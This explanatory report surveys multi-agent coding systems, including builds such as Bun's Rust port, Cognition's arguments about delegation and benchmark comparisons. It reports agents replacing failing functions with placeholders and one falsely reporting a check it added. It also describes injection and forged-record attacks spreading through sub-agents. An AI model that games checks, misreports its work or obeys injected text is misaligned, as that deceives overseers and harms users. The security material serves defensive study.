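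Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on the rest. About two minutes into the full run, agents began undoing one another's work with Git commands, so he changed the workflow's instructions to forbid those commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced some of the functions that did not compile with empty placeholders, and he changed the instructions again. Once the tests were running on Bun's servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

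The port also used fresh agents as reviewers, at least two for each agent that wrote code. In one of Sumner's examples, the reviewer saw only the changed lines and was told to assume they were wrong. It found that the code, which had compiled without an error, would free a piece of memory while another library was still using it, and that the library would then free it again.

But 19 known regressions got past the reviewers and the tests. Most came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. In one, a step that the program needed was inside a check. Rust leaves such checks out of released versions, so the step disappeared. A fresh reviewer starts without the author's reasoning, but if it runs on the same model, it may make the same mistake. Sumner's examples show that his reviewers caught real bugs, but he does not compare them with an agent that checks its own work,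 so it is unclear how many of those bugs they caught because they were fresh.

About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust's compiler does not enforce all its usual protections against memory errors. Sumner also has an interest in the outcome, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used an unreleased Anthropic model for much of the work.

### Cases from the autumn of 2026

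According to Understanding AI, OpenAI announced in September that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. This result supports the general claim about computing power more than the claim about software, where agents have to keep changing the same product without breaking it.

Oliver Zehentleitner (2026), in *Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window*, describes a project closer to what an individual programmer might attempt. In October he built an application called lasteverLM in 78 hours, using agents in separate sessions for areas such as infrastructure, search and user accounts. A head agent coordinated them, but he still put in 20 to 24 hours himself, roughly one hour for every three or four that passed.

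*One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, a November report by a user called rulestack, describes a single prompt that ran for 23 hours. About two thirds of the tokens went to 22 long-running teammate agents. A large token count is a poor guide to how much useful work agents did, because tokens also go to repeated reading, waiting and messages between agents. So even if token use explains most of the benefit of using many agents, a run this large is not necessarily among the best.

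### What a build cannot show without a comparison

These projects show that a group of agents can produce a certain result. Showing that the group did better than one agent would require giving a single agent the same model, tests, token budget and human help, then comparing quality, time and cost. None of the three large builds included this comparison, so their success could be due to the model, the tests or the person in charge as much as to the division of work.

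Carlini's only comparison is between models. Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working compiler but could not use it to build any large project, whereas Opus 4.6 could. Lin started with a single agent, which eventually built a simple browser without JavaScript. He judged, without testing it, that one agent would take far too long to build a complete browser, so he moved to many.

The builds are better evidence of speed. Sixteen agents working for two weeks add up to 224 days of agent time, so one agent doing the same work in sequence would have needed more than seven months. The same calculation for Bun gives 704 days, which is an upper limit because 64 agents ran only at the peak. The real savings are smaller, since a single agent would not have spent time overwriting other agents' changes.

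After criticizing Cursor's browser, embedding-shapes spent three days building one with a single Codex agent. It came to 20,000 lines, compared with about 1.6 million for Cursor's, and used no outside Rust libraries. Simon Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, tried it on his own site and found that it displayed the page well, apart from a missing image. The comparison was not fair, because a skilled programmer guided the agent throughout and aimed only for a basic browser, but it weakened the claim that such a project needed thousands of agents. Replying to Imustaskforhelp on Hacker News, Willison wrote that sub-agents had worked well for him in speeding up problems that divide easily, but that he was still waiting for a compelling example of a swarm.

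The futurist Ramez Naam similarly argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026) that extra agents let people solve more problems in a given time, but that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as the number of agents grows. He says there is less experimental data than he would like. For programming, the most direct evidence comes from controlled comparisons of parallel and sequential runs, which the section on software quality covers.

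## The case for keeping decisions with one agent

The best-known argument against dividing software work among agents comes from Walden Yan, co-founder of Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. He published *Don't Build Multi-Agents* on 12 June 2025, a day before Anthropic described its research system. Yan (2025) grants that parallel sub-agents are tempting but says they make software fragile, because no agent knows everything the others have decided. He bases his case on Cognition's experience with Devin and an example about a game, and gives no measurements.

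### Two principles and a mismatched game

A user asks for a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which a bird flies between green pipes. The main agent asks one sub-agent for a moving background with pipes and another for a bird that the player can steer up and down. The first sub-agent misreads its task and builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the original. The main agent then has to combine the two.

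Copying the user's request into both delegation messages is not enough to solve this. In practice, an agent has usually exchanged several messages with the user and read some files before it delegates, and any of those details can change what a subtask means. Yan's first principle is therefore that agents should share context, including full transcripts rather than single messages.

In Yan's second version of the example, both sub-agents have that context and understand their tasks. But the user never specified a visual style, and neither sub-agent can see what the other is drawing, so each chooses its own style and the bird doesn't match the background. This leads to the second principle, that actions carry implicit decisions and that conflicting decisions produce bad results. By default, he would rule out any design that breaks either principle.

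### Why code suffers more than research

Suppose that child A writes a function for the web shop that looks up a discount code, while child B writes the checkout page that uses it. Both follow their instructions, but the instructions leave a few things open:

| Unstated decision | Child A's function | Child B's page |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the function | find_discount | get_discount |
| Format of a 15% discount | 15 | 0.15 |
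| Response to an unknown code | Returns an empty value | Expects an error |

The wrong name stops the program as soon as anyone tests the page. The last mismatch may go unnoticed until a customer types an expired code. If the two sub-agents had been researching discount providers instead, one might have reported 15% and the other 0.15, and the main agent would have understood both, but code works only if its parts use the same format.

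*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents that received separate requests for the same code. In 53% of the failures on tasks whose two halves had to work together, the code merged without a conflict but broke because the halves disagreed on a name, a function's inputs or the shape of the data. Agents can still miss such mismatches when they talk to each other. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that agreed on exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use.

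### What ten hand-offs can lose

A requirement can also disappear on its way to a child. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a session with Yan, compares delegation to a game of telephone. The losses add up quickly. Suppose, as an invented figure, that each hand-off keeps a given requirement with probability 0.95 and that the losses are independent:

```text
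Kept in one hand-off:             0.95
Kept in all ten hand-offs:        0.95^10 = about 0.60
Five requirements, all kept:      0.60^5  = about 0.08
```

The calculation is the same for a chain of ten hand-offs and for a parent agent that briefs ten sub-agents, because in both cases ten messages have to include the requirement.

Real losses are unlikely to be independent, since the same model often writes all the messages and tends to miss the same things. If the model never drops the most prominent 90% of requirements and drops the other 10% half the time, the average chance of surviving one hand-off is still 0.95. But about 90% of requirements now survive all ten hand-offs, while each of the subtler ones has a 1 in 1,024 chance. One loss can also make the next more likely, because a requirement that has become vague in one summary is easier to leave out of the next. But a child may recover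 a lost requirement from the project's instruction files or from a failing test.

There is a formal version of the argument. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply a theorem called the data processing inequality. If Y is the correct answer, C the full context and M a message written from that context, then

```text
I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)
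```

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can't contain more information about the answer than the context it came from, so an agent with the whole context should do at least as well as one that has only the message. This holds if the agent makes perfect use of its context, which real models don't do when the context is long.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, drop that assumption. In their model, a longer context makes each step more likely to fail, while each hand-off loses some information. Delegation helps once the failures it avoids outweigh the information it loses. They measured both effects on a ledger-reconciliation task and predicted that a chain of fresh agents, each handling five transactions, would overtake a single agent at around ten transactions. The chain did better at all three lengths they tried (20, 50 and 100 transactions).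 They used only one model and one task, and they did not test lengths near the predicted crossover. Their agents also worked in sequence, so the result supports using fresh contexts but is not evidence about agents that write at the same time.

### One thread, compressed history and read-only children

Yan's simplest alternative is a single agent that does everything in order, so it can see its earlier choices when it makes the next one. This is slower, and a long task eventually fills the agent's context window. For those tasks, he suggests using a separate model to compress the history into key details, events and decisions. Cognition trained a small model to do this, but Yan warns that it is hard to get right.

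Anchan and Sen point out that when a system shortens its own history, this is a kind of hand-off, because the agent continues with only what the summary kept. The arithmetic above therefore still applies to a single thread, though a single thread does avoid having two agents make conflicting choices at the same moment. In long threads, models also gradually stop following instructions from early in the session. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source tool that shortens older tool results in stages and inserts reminders of the rules when they become relevant.

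The main compromise is to let sub-agents search the code and answer questions while the main agent makes every edit. Yan's example in 2025 was Claude Code, whose sub-agents at the time never worked in parallel with the main agent and usually only answered a question. Claude Code has since moved far from that design. In OpenDev, the harness gives each sub-agent a filtered list of tools, and planning mode is limited to read-only tools.

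Read-only children still make unstated decisions, such as which folders to search. As jxnl.co points out, two of them may return conflicting answers, and the main agent then has to choose between them without having seen what they read. But these mistakes are easier to catch before they do damage. If a child wrongly reports that no other code uses a function, nothing breaks until the main agent deletes the function, and it can run its own search first.

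### Replies from the other side

Supporters of delegation can answer the first principle with forks, which pass on the parent's whole conversation. Forks that run side by side still can't see each other's later choices, so the second principle needs a different answer. One is to write the decisions down before the children start. For the discount example, the main agent could create this file:

```python
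class Discount(TypedDict):
    percent: int  # 15 means 15 per cent

def find_discount(code: str) -> Discount:
    """Raises UnknownCode if the shop does not recognise the code."""
```

Both children now have the same name, format and error. For agents that work as equals, *CooperBench* recommends similar steps, such as pasting a function's exact inputs and outputs into a message so the other agent can rely on them. In one of its examples, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported doing so, but the check was missing from the merged code.

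*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats parallel coding as a scheduling problem, because an agent warned about another's edit has often already written the conflicting code. Planning each agent's changes in advance avoids this, but an interface file covers only the decisions the main agent thought of. In the earlier payment example, a file that fixed the function's inputs and outputs would not have prevented the two-minute wait.

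Another reply is that newer models are better at briefing their sub-agents. Tests by Mediratta and colleagues offer some support for this. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 pairs of requests in several ways. In contradictory pairs, both requests change the same code and their obvious solutions clash, so an agent has to design one solution that serves both. In complementary pairs, the two halves must share an interface.

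| How the agents worked | Contradictory pairs solved | Complementary pairs solved |
|---|---|---|
| One agent did both | 62% | 86% |
| A main agent knew both and gave each to a child | 58% | 77% |
| One agent worked after the other in the same code | 54% | 77% |
| Two worked at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two worked at once and could exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
| As above, but each also knew the other's request | 56% | 83% |

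The large drop occurs when no agent knows both requests, and a message channel alone does little to reduce it. When the main agent knew both, delegation lowered the score by only a few points. The four-point gap on contradictory pairs amounts to at most three tasks, since there were 85 pairs in total. These results support Yan's emphasis on shared context but weaken the case for a default ban on delegation, at least for strong models and two children. With weaker, openly available models, delegation lowered the average from 60% to 46% on contradictory pairs and from 72% to 59% on complementary ones. The main agent may also have run its two children one after the other, which would have made conflicts less likely than if they had worked in parallel.

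More context did not always help. When two agents worked in turn, the second overwrote the first one's work in 30% of hand-offs if it could also see the history of the first one's edits, compared with 15% if it could not. The transcripts suggest that the second agent often mistook those edits for failed attempts at its own task.

### What Cognition changed in 2026

Cognition revised its position on 22 April 2026. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) writes that models have become better at using tools, recognizing the limits of their context and summarizing what a collaborator needs. Use of Devin among Cognition's largest customers had also grown about eightfold in six months, and people were struggling to manage and review the work. Rising costs made it attractive to combine cheap and expensive models. Yan now accepts designs in which several agents contribute ideas while one does the writing.

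He still rejects groups of agents that write in parallel and negotiate with each other, which he calls "mostly a distraction". The browser and compiler projects haven't changed his mind, because they had a simple test of success that most software lacks.

One design Yan accepts is a reviewer for code that Devin has written. It finds an average of two bugs in each pull request (a set of changes submitted for approval), and Cognition classes about 58% of them as severe. The reviewer works best when it shares no context with the writer, which departs from the first principle. It reads only the changes, so its context stays short, and it can question a bad instruction from the user that the writer followed. Devin then uses its knowledge of the conversation to decide which findings to act on. These are the company's own figures, and Yan does not publish results for a reviewer that shared context.

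In another design, a cheaper model calls a stronger one for advice, and Yan recommends passing on the full context. Cognition's SWE-1.5 model was too weak for this because it couldn't identify when it needed advice or on what. Pairing Claude with GPT worked better. An adviser therefore needs the writer's full context, while a reviewer may do better without it.

Devin can now also manage other Devins. Cognition's *Devin can now manage Devins* suggests having it find ten recently changed features, start a session to test each one and summarize the results. In Latent Space's *The Age of Async Agents*, a podcast recorded before the April essay, Yan said that letting Devins message one another freely had been chaotic, but that having one Devin divide the task among others, each on its own machine, had worked. He was more hopeful than in 2025, partly because Devin now sometimes told him he was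 wrong, and two agents with different information need to be able to disagree. But he said that a single Devin, left running for long enough, had handled surprisingly large projects.

Anthropic has changed its position further. In 2025 it doubted that most coding tasks included enough work that could be done in parallel to suit multiple agents. Within a year it had released workflows that can start hundreds of sub-agents.

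Managed Devins stretch the rule that only one agent writes. Yan discusses using them for a feature that takes ten pull requests or a change that affects a dozen services, where several children may be writing code at once, each making its own unstated decisions. He reports that managers gave overly detailed instructions despite having little context on the code, and acted as if their children had the same information they did. Children also didn't pass on discoveries that other children needed. In 2025 he predicted that good communication between agents would come "for free" as they got better at talking to people. In April 2026 he wrote that each of these faults had taken dedicated work to fix and that Cognition was still improving on all of them.

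## The case for enforced limits on every sub-agent

Cognition's fixes for its managed Devins address misunderstandings between agents. Security researchers worry that a sub-agent will understand its instructions but follow some that came from an attacker. In their view, starting a sub-agent creates a new actor with its own memory, tools and authority, so its limits belong in the harness, where nothing it reads can change them. If the delegation message merely asks the sub-agent to be careful, the model may still follow the attacker's instructions. People who hold this view can favour many agents or few, because they are concerned with what each one can do.

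### Prompt injection and least privilege

Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from an association of AI companies, traces the problem to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. A model receives the user's request and the contents of a file as one stream of text. In the web shop, the server logs might include customers' delivery notes. A customer could then write instructions to AI agents in a delivery note, and the sub-agent that reads the logs would receive them, even though the customer has no access to the shop's computers.

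Coding tools read a lot of text written by strangers, and attackers can hide instructions in it. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI red team, lists repositories, pull requests, Git histories and instruction files such as CLAUDE.md as possible sources of such instructions. The tools also run commands with the programmer's own permissions, so an attacker who steers the agent gets the programmer's access.

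The usual remedy is least privilege, giving each program or person only the access that the task requires. The Frontier Model Forum argues that security should not depend on detecting injections alone, and recommends fixed limits outside the agent's reasoning that no text can override. If the log reader can't edit files, the planted sentence can't make it edit one, but the sentence can still affect what the log reader writes in its report.

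### Three rules for a tree of agents

*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) turns this principle into exact rules. It models the agents as a tree with the main agent at the root. Every other agent has exactly one parent and a role, such as retrieval or verification, that determines which tools, files and services it may use. Each child also has a memory mode that determines whether it inherits all of its parent's memory, a selected part or none. Memory includes the context window and stored notes.

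The model has three invariants, conditions that must hold whatever the language models do. In the first two, a is the parent and b is its child, while in the third they can be any two agents.

```text
Memory:       m(b) ⊆ m(a)       if b inherits everything
              m(b) ⊆ σ(a, b)    if b inherits a selected part
              m(b) ⊆ ∅          if b inherits nothing

Resources:    Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b))

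Termination:  Terminate(a, b) ⇒ kill ∈ κ(a) and ((a, b) ∈ E or a = a0)
```

The memory rule limits a child to the memory its mode allows. Here m(a) is the parent's memory, and σ(a, b) is the part the parent selected for this child. The last case makes sense only for inherited memory, since every child needs at least a task.

The resource rule limits a child b to the resources its role requires. ρ(b) is the child's role, and τ lists the resources for that role.

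Under the termination rule, an agent may stop another only if its permitted operations include stopping agents and it is either the other agent's parent or the main agent.

Under these rules, the log reader in the web shop would receive only the names of the logs from the conversation. It could read and search those files, but it could not stop the sub-agent running the tests.

The memory rule does not always prevent a sub-agent from inheriting harmful content. A fork in Claude Code is supposed to receive everything, so copying the whole conversation follows the rule even if it includes planted text. The rule helps only if a designer has chosen a narrower mode for that sub-agent.

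### How a planted instruction spreads

If every child starts with a full copy of its parent's memory, a planted instruction ε in the main agent's memory reaches every descendant:

```text
ε ∈ m(a0)  ⇒  ε ∈ m(b) for every descendant b
```

In the earlier example of a tree with 84 sub-agents, all 84 would end up with the planted sentence, even if none of them read the poisoned page. An agent started to write tests would have it just as one browsing the web would.

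A sub-agent that starts from a narrow prompt is less exposed, because it gets the planted text only if its parent passes it on. Claude Code's fresh sub-agents start this way, but an instruction planted in the project's CLAUDE.md files still reaches most of them without passing through the main conversation. NVIDIA recommends blocking all agent edits to such files, so that any changes must be made by hand.

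Memory that lasts between sessions is another route for malicious instructions. According to Anthropic's documentation from July 2026, a Claude Code sub-agent with this feature starts with up to 200 lines of its own saved notes. If one of those notes came from a web page containing malicious instructions, the next session would begin with it.

Cleaning the parent doesn't clean a child that is already running. Suppose the main agent has picked up a planted instruction and starts a child with a full copy of its memory:

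```text
10:00  The parent starts the child. Both have the planted text.
10:05  The user notices the text and removes it from the parent's memory.
10:10  The child reaches a step to which the text applies, and still has it.
```

The same gap affects legitimate corrections. If a sub-agent is already running when the user tells the main agent to leave the customer database alone, the instruction reaches the sub-agent only if the main agent passes it on. Giving sub-agents less memory at the start doesn't solve this, because even a small copy can go out of date. A sub-agent that the main agent resumes later also keeps any planted text it read earlier.

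### Demonstrations on three frameworks

Cai and colleagues tested these weaknesses on OpenClaw, a widely used open-source personal agent. They ran the tests in isolated containers with invented files, keeping most of the default settings but turning on command-line access.

In one demonstration, a sub-agent with an unrelated task followed a rule the researchers had given only to the main agent. In another, a sub-agent made changes to the computer unrelated to its role, and the framework blocked none of them. A third sub-agent stopped a sibling because of an instruction in a message in its own conversation.

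The demonstration of outdated memory is less direct. The main agent approved a shared file, a child changed the file, and the approval stayed in place. This shows a real fault, but it doesn't test whether a child keeps following an instruction after the parent has lost it. The argument that it does is based on OpenClaw's design, which doesn't update a child's memory after the child starts.

The researchers repeated the tests with models from MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI, and all showed the same core behaviour. They conclude that the fault lies in the framework and that changing the model gives no meaningful protection. That conclusion best fits the missing access checks, though a model that refused to stop its sibling would have prevented that particular failure.

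Two other open-source frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, had fewer weaknesses. Both start each child for a single task, with a prompt written for its role. Children therefore inherit less and have no lasting conversation through which someone could tell them to stop a sibling. But neither framework formally ties a child's tools to its role or passes later corrections to a running child. Hermes does ask the user to confirm some critical commands. Cai and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to missing features rather than deliberate security design, so it could disappear as the frameworks add features.

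These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible. The researchers don't give success rates, and they assume that an attacker has already taken over one agent.

### How often agents act on what other agents tell them

Other researchers have measured this and got very different results. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested carried out a harmful command when another agent requested it, even with no attempt to disguise the request. Cai and colleagues note that these included models that had resisted the same command when it was injected directly. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 100% figure is weak evidence about current ones.

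*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that, in a test system with six agents, instructions hidden in messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, and attacks that spread through the main agent succeeded 28% of the time. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a prompt meant to extract a secret from a main agent with sub-agents. The prompt failed in all five trials when sent once, but succeeded in three out of five when the attacker sent it up to 15 times. Five trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that a system's resistance to one attempt is weak evidence that it will resist repeated ones.

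*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when sub-agents disagree, on a much larger scale. The main agent had four sub-agents, one of which had a risky goal, such as carrying out a planted instruction. The main agent could not change files itself, so every change went through a sub-agent it had chosen. The test produced 27,826 valid runs across 16 combinations of model and harness.

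When another sub-agent contradicted the risky advice, the main agent still acted on the advice in 72.0% of cases on average, with rates ranging from 48.0% to 100% across combinations. This did not always end in damage. Among the eight models tested in the OpenCode harness, the two Kimi models acted on contradicted advice most often but had the lowest scores for final harm. The 72.0% average covers only runs in which a contradiction arrived. When the main agent could consult as few sub-agents as it liked, 73.2% of tasks produced no contradicting evidence.

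The timing of a correction made a large difference. When all four child agents reported and the main agent changed course before the first action, the risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks, compared with 56.5% when it changed course afterwards.

Labels showing each child's model family also influenced the main agent. Reversing these labels raised the share of tasks in which it obtained the risky response from 25.9% to 74.6%. Mao and colleagues tested hiding the labels as a defence, using one model, MiniMax M3, in three harnesses. Hiding them improved 20 of 24 measures, but final harm rose slightly in two of the harnesses. Certifying the labels as genuine increased final harm in all three. A certificate proves which model a child runs on, but the child may still have read something poisoned.

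### A child as quarantine

There is a good argument that sub-agents can make a system safer. A new sub-agent that has only reading and searching tools, and none of the user's conversation, can't change anything. It can read an untrusted page and write a report, while the main agent, which has the powerful tools, never receives the original text. If one agent did everything, any instruction planted in the page would be in the same context window as the user's request, and the agent could use any of its tools to follow it.

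But the sub-agent's report is a channel back to the main agent. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested how much gets through that channel in unmodified copies of Claude Code and Codex. They wrote 180 questions about fictional events, each with two possible answers, and stored the evidence in a set of files. They then added forged records that supported the wrong answer and left the genuine record in place. Most forgeries had two clues for a careful reader: they were older than the record they claimed to correct, and they lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had.

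In Claude Code, the main agent ran on Claude Opus 5 and the weaker child on Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, the main agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and the weaker child on GPT-5.6 Terra. The table shows how many of the 180 answers were wrong because of the forgery.

| Tool and forgery | Main agent reads the files | Weaker model reads alone | Weaker child reports to main agent | Equally strong child reports |
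|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, expert's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries together | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, expert's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | Not tested | 128 | Not tested |
| Claude Code, correction notice without the clues | 175 | Not tested | 173 | Not tested |

The quarantine blocked explicit instructions planted in the files wherever the researchers tried them, but it let false information through.

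Part of the reason is that the child often left the problem out of its report. With several forgeries present, Opus noticed the missing catalogue line in all 180 runs when it read the files itself, but Haiku reported it in only 96. Even with that warning, Opus accepted the false claim in 21 of those 96 runs.

Wang and Mannby's conclusion that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent goes slightly further than their results support. With several forgeries together, the pair of agents made far fewer mistakes than Haiku did alone. They also report only two failures in 1,080 trials in which a main agent read the files itself, but that total excludes the forgeries that fooled main agents on their own. For example, in the last row of the table, the forgery had no clues, and delegation made no difference because Opus believed it anyway.

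The set-up also forced the main agent to delegate, and it used a weaker sub-agent than Claude Code starts by default. The attack failed when the researchers tried it in a code repository, where the main agent could check a claim with one search. The clearest lesson for programmers is that giving untrusted material to a cheaper model to save money is also a security decision.

A stricter report format, like the schema in the earlier workflow example, can limit what a child can report. If a child has to choose from a fixed list, its report can't contain a planted command, but the child can still choose the wrong item. Each question in this experiment had only two answers, so even a one-word report could have carried the error.

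Checking against the source worked better. In a smaller test with 40 questions, 15 answers were wrong without any defence. The number fell to three when the sub-agent had to quote the original record, to one when it received a warning that the files might be unreliable, and to none when the main agent read the record itself. But quoting weakens the quarantine, because the attacker's exact words may reach the agent with the powerful tools.

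### A register, labels and a revocation log

Cai and colleagues propose a capability register to enforce the resource and termination rules. When a parent starts a child, it registers the tools and operations the child's role requires, and the harness checks every call against that entry. No agent can change the entry afterwards, and a parent can't grant anything it doesn't have itself. If a child tries to stop a sibling, the harness holds the request until the parent confirms it.

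The register is only as strict as the list for each role. A sub-agent that runs tests has to execute commands, and a planted instruction can use the same permission. The register would check that the command was on the list, but not whether it served the assigned task or the planted instruction.

For memory, they propose dividing the parent's memory into labelled segments and giving a child only the segments that its role is cleared to see. Written as a formula, where ℓ(s) is the label of segment s, the child gets:

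```text
m(b) = { s ∈ m(a) : ℓ(s) is within the clearance of ρ(b) }
```

The researchers acknowledge that this depends on accurate labels. Their example ranks text by secrecy, as public, relevant to one task or privileged. Text from a poisoned web page would naturally count as public, so every child agent could inherit it. A defence against injection also needs labels for where text came from and how far to trust it.

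The third proposal is a revocation log, a shared list that records when a piece of memory changes or is no longer valid. Before a child acts on something it remembers, it looks for a later entry that revokes it:

```text
c is valid  ⇔  the log has no entry (revoke, segment of c, t) with t > t0
```

Here c is the remembered item and t0 is the time when the child started. In the earlier timeline, removing the planted text at 10:05 would create a log entry, and the child would find it at 10:10. But someone has to notice the text first, and the log can't undo what the child did before then. A model left to do the checking may fail to check, so Cai and colleagues suggest a stronger version in which the harness checks before it saves a change. A child may also have rewritten the planted instruction in its own notes, possibly without a link to the original segment.

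The researchers explain how each defence would have stopped their demonstrations, but do not report measurements of a working version.

CaMeL, an older design, does track where data came from. It converts the user's request into a restricted program and runs it in an interpreter that follows each piece of data and applies security rules, so text from a web page can't change which actions the program takes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the idea to a main agent with two to four specialized sub-agents. Protecting individual agents substantially reduced success on ordinary tasks, and protecting the whole group usually reduced it a little more. CaMeL also wouldn't recognize a forged record as false, because its rules concern where data came from and how it may be used.

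### Tool lists and what they miss

In Claude Code, the simplest enforced limit is the tools line in a sub-agent's definition file, which works as an allowlist. A sub-agent without that line inherits every tool available to sub-agents, including connections to outside services. The disallowedTools field only removes the tools it names from that set. An allowlist is safer because it also excludes tools added to the project later.

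Both kinds of list can leave more access than the author intended. Anthropic's July documentation includes this example:

```yaml
disallowedTools: Write, Edit
```

The child loses the two editing tools but keeps Bash, which can also write to files through shell commands. Whether such a write succeeds depends on the session's permission rules and on any sandbox, a restricted environment in which the commands run. An author who wants a read-only child has to leave out Bash as well.

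Other settings in the same documentation can widen a child's access:

- Turning on lasting memory for a child automatically gives it the tools for reading, writing and editing files.
- If the parent's permission mode accepts edits automatically or skips permission prompts, it overrides a stricter mode in the child's definition.
- A definition can let a child start its own children, but the harness ignores any list of which types it may start.

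A carefully defined sub-agent can still have broad authority if the main session is permissive. For finer control, an author can add a hook, a script that inspects each tool call before it runs. Anthropic's example hook lets a sub-agent query a database but blocks commands that contain words such as INSERT or DELETE.

NVIDIA explains that such checks are not enough for coding agents because the harness can inspect a command before it starts but can't monitor what happens once that command launches another program. Attackers often use a permitted tool to reach a forbidden one. NVIDIA therefore wants the operating system to enforce the main limits, so that they cover every process in the sandbox, however it started. At a minimum, it recommends blocking connections to unknown sites, changes to files outside the project folder and any change to the agent's own configuration. It also recommends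 giving an agent only the passwords and access keys needed for the current task.

Gaps in enforcement are common. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) examined eleven agents, including Kimi Code, OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero, and confirmed 104 vulnerabilities that a malicious skill could exploit. Eight of the agents had optional approval layers that covered 89 of these vulnerabilities, but 31 of the 89 remained exploitable with the layers on. The layers never checked some dangerous operations, and others fell outside the policy.

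*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a research system, builds the limit into the programming language instead. An agent acts by writing code, which can use only the tools available at that point in the surrounding program. The same limit applies to any sub-agent it starts. A compiler checks each piece of code before it runs, and if one line breaks the rules, none of it runs. The system limits what a model can reach if planted text influences it, but doesn't try to prevent that influence.

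LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 ordinary customer-service and similar tasks, about the same as the comparison agent, so strict limits need not make an agent less useful. But a nested call in LACUNA has access to everything its parent had, plus the values the parent has computed since. LACUNA therefore restricts tools tightly but inherited memory hardly at all, so planted text could still spread between agents, even though each agent could do little with it.

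### Scanning the report

Since version 2.1.210, from July 2026, Claude Code's harness has also scanned each sub-agent's report before the main agent reads it. If the report imitates Claude Code's own system messages or the markers for a new speaker, the harness inserts a backslash so that the imitation reads as ordinary text. If the report imitates a system tag or mentions certain permission settings, the harness adds a warning line at the top.

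The scan does not judge whether a report is malicious, and it never deletes or rewords anything. A polite sentence recommending a harmful command could pass without a warning, and so could the false answers in Wang and Mannby's experiment, which looked like ordinary findings. Anthropic says the scan is no substitute for restricting what a child can reach, and that any tool call resulting from a report still has to pass the session's permission checks and sandbox.

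A filter that tries to recognize malicious text can make a model worse at ordinary tasks and still let some attacks through. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested one such filter, PIGuard, with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The filter cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from less than 10% to zero, but it also cut success on ordinary tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%. New attacks generated to get around the filter succeeded 8.2% of the time.

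## Whether parallel sub-agents produce better software

The large builds had no single-agent comparison, and Yan's 2025 argument against parallel writers included no measurements. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a much broader test of both views. They gave the same 354 tasks to Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, once with sub-agents on and once with them off. The 2,124 runs cost $20,780 at standard prices. Sub-agents helped with some very large jobs, made two of the three tools worse at small ones, and nearly always used more tokens and time.

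### The tasks and the results

Li and colleagues paired each tool with one model: GPT-5.4 for Codex, Claude Opus 5 for Claude Code and Kimi K3 for Kimi Code. The model, prompt and time limit stayed the same in both modes. The tasks came from five benchmarks:

- SWE-bench Verified asks for a fix to one reported problem in an existing project, usually a matter of a few dozen lines.
- RepoZero asks for a Python package rewritten in JavaScript, or a C library rewritten in Rust.
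- NL2Repo asks for a whole code library, starting from a written specification and an empty folder.
- ProgramBench asks for a copy of a command-line program. The agent can read the documentation and run the original, but can't see its source code.
- LoopsBench asks for a long series of development steps that depend on one another.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that each tool fully solved, first without sub-agents and then with them. The last row adds up the results of the five benchmarks.

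| Benchmark | Tasks | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 71.0 → 71.0 | 83.0 → 59.0 | 77.0 → 59.0 |
| RepoZero | 150 | 40.0 → 40.7 | 42.7 → 26.7 | 37.3 → 38.7 |
| NL2Repo | 26 | 34.6 → 57.7 | 57.7 → 65.4 | 57.7 → 46.2 |
| ProgramBench | 50 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| LoopsBench | 28 | 21.4 → 25.0 | 7.1 → 21.4 | 25.0 → 25.0 |
| All | 354 | 41.2 → 43.5 | 46.3 → 34.5 | 43.8 → 38.4 |

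Claude Code's results varied most between benchmarks. With sub-agents, it solved 24 fewer tasks on SWE-bench Verified but four more on LoopsBench, where the sample was much smaller. Over all five benchmarks, it solved 42 fewer tasks and Kimi Code solved 19 fewer. Statistical tests by Li and colleagues suggest that neither drop was due to chance. Codex solved eight more, which could have been due to chance.

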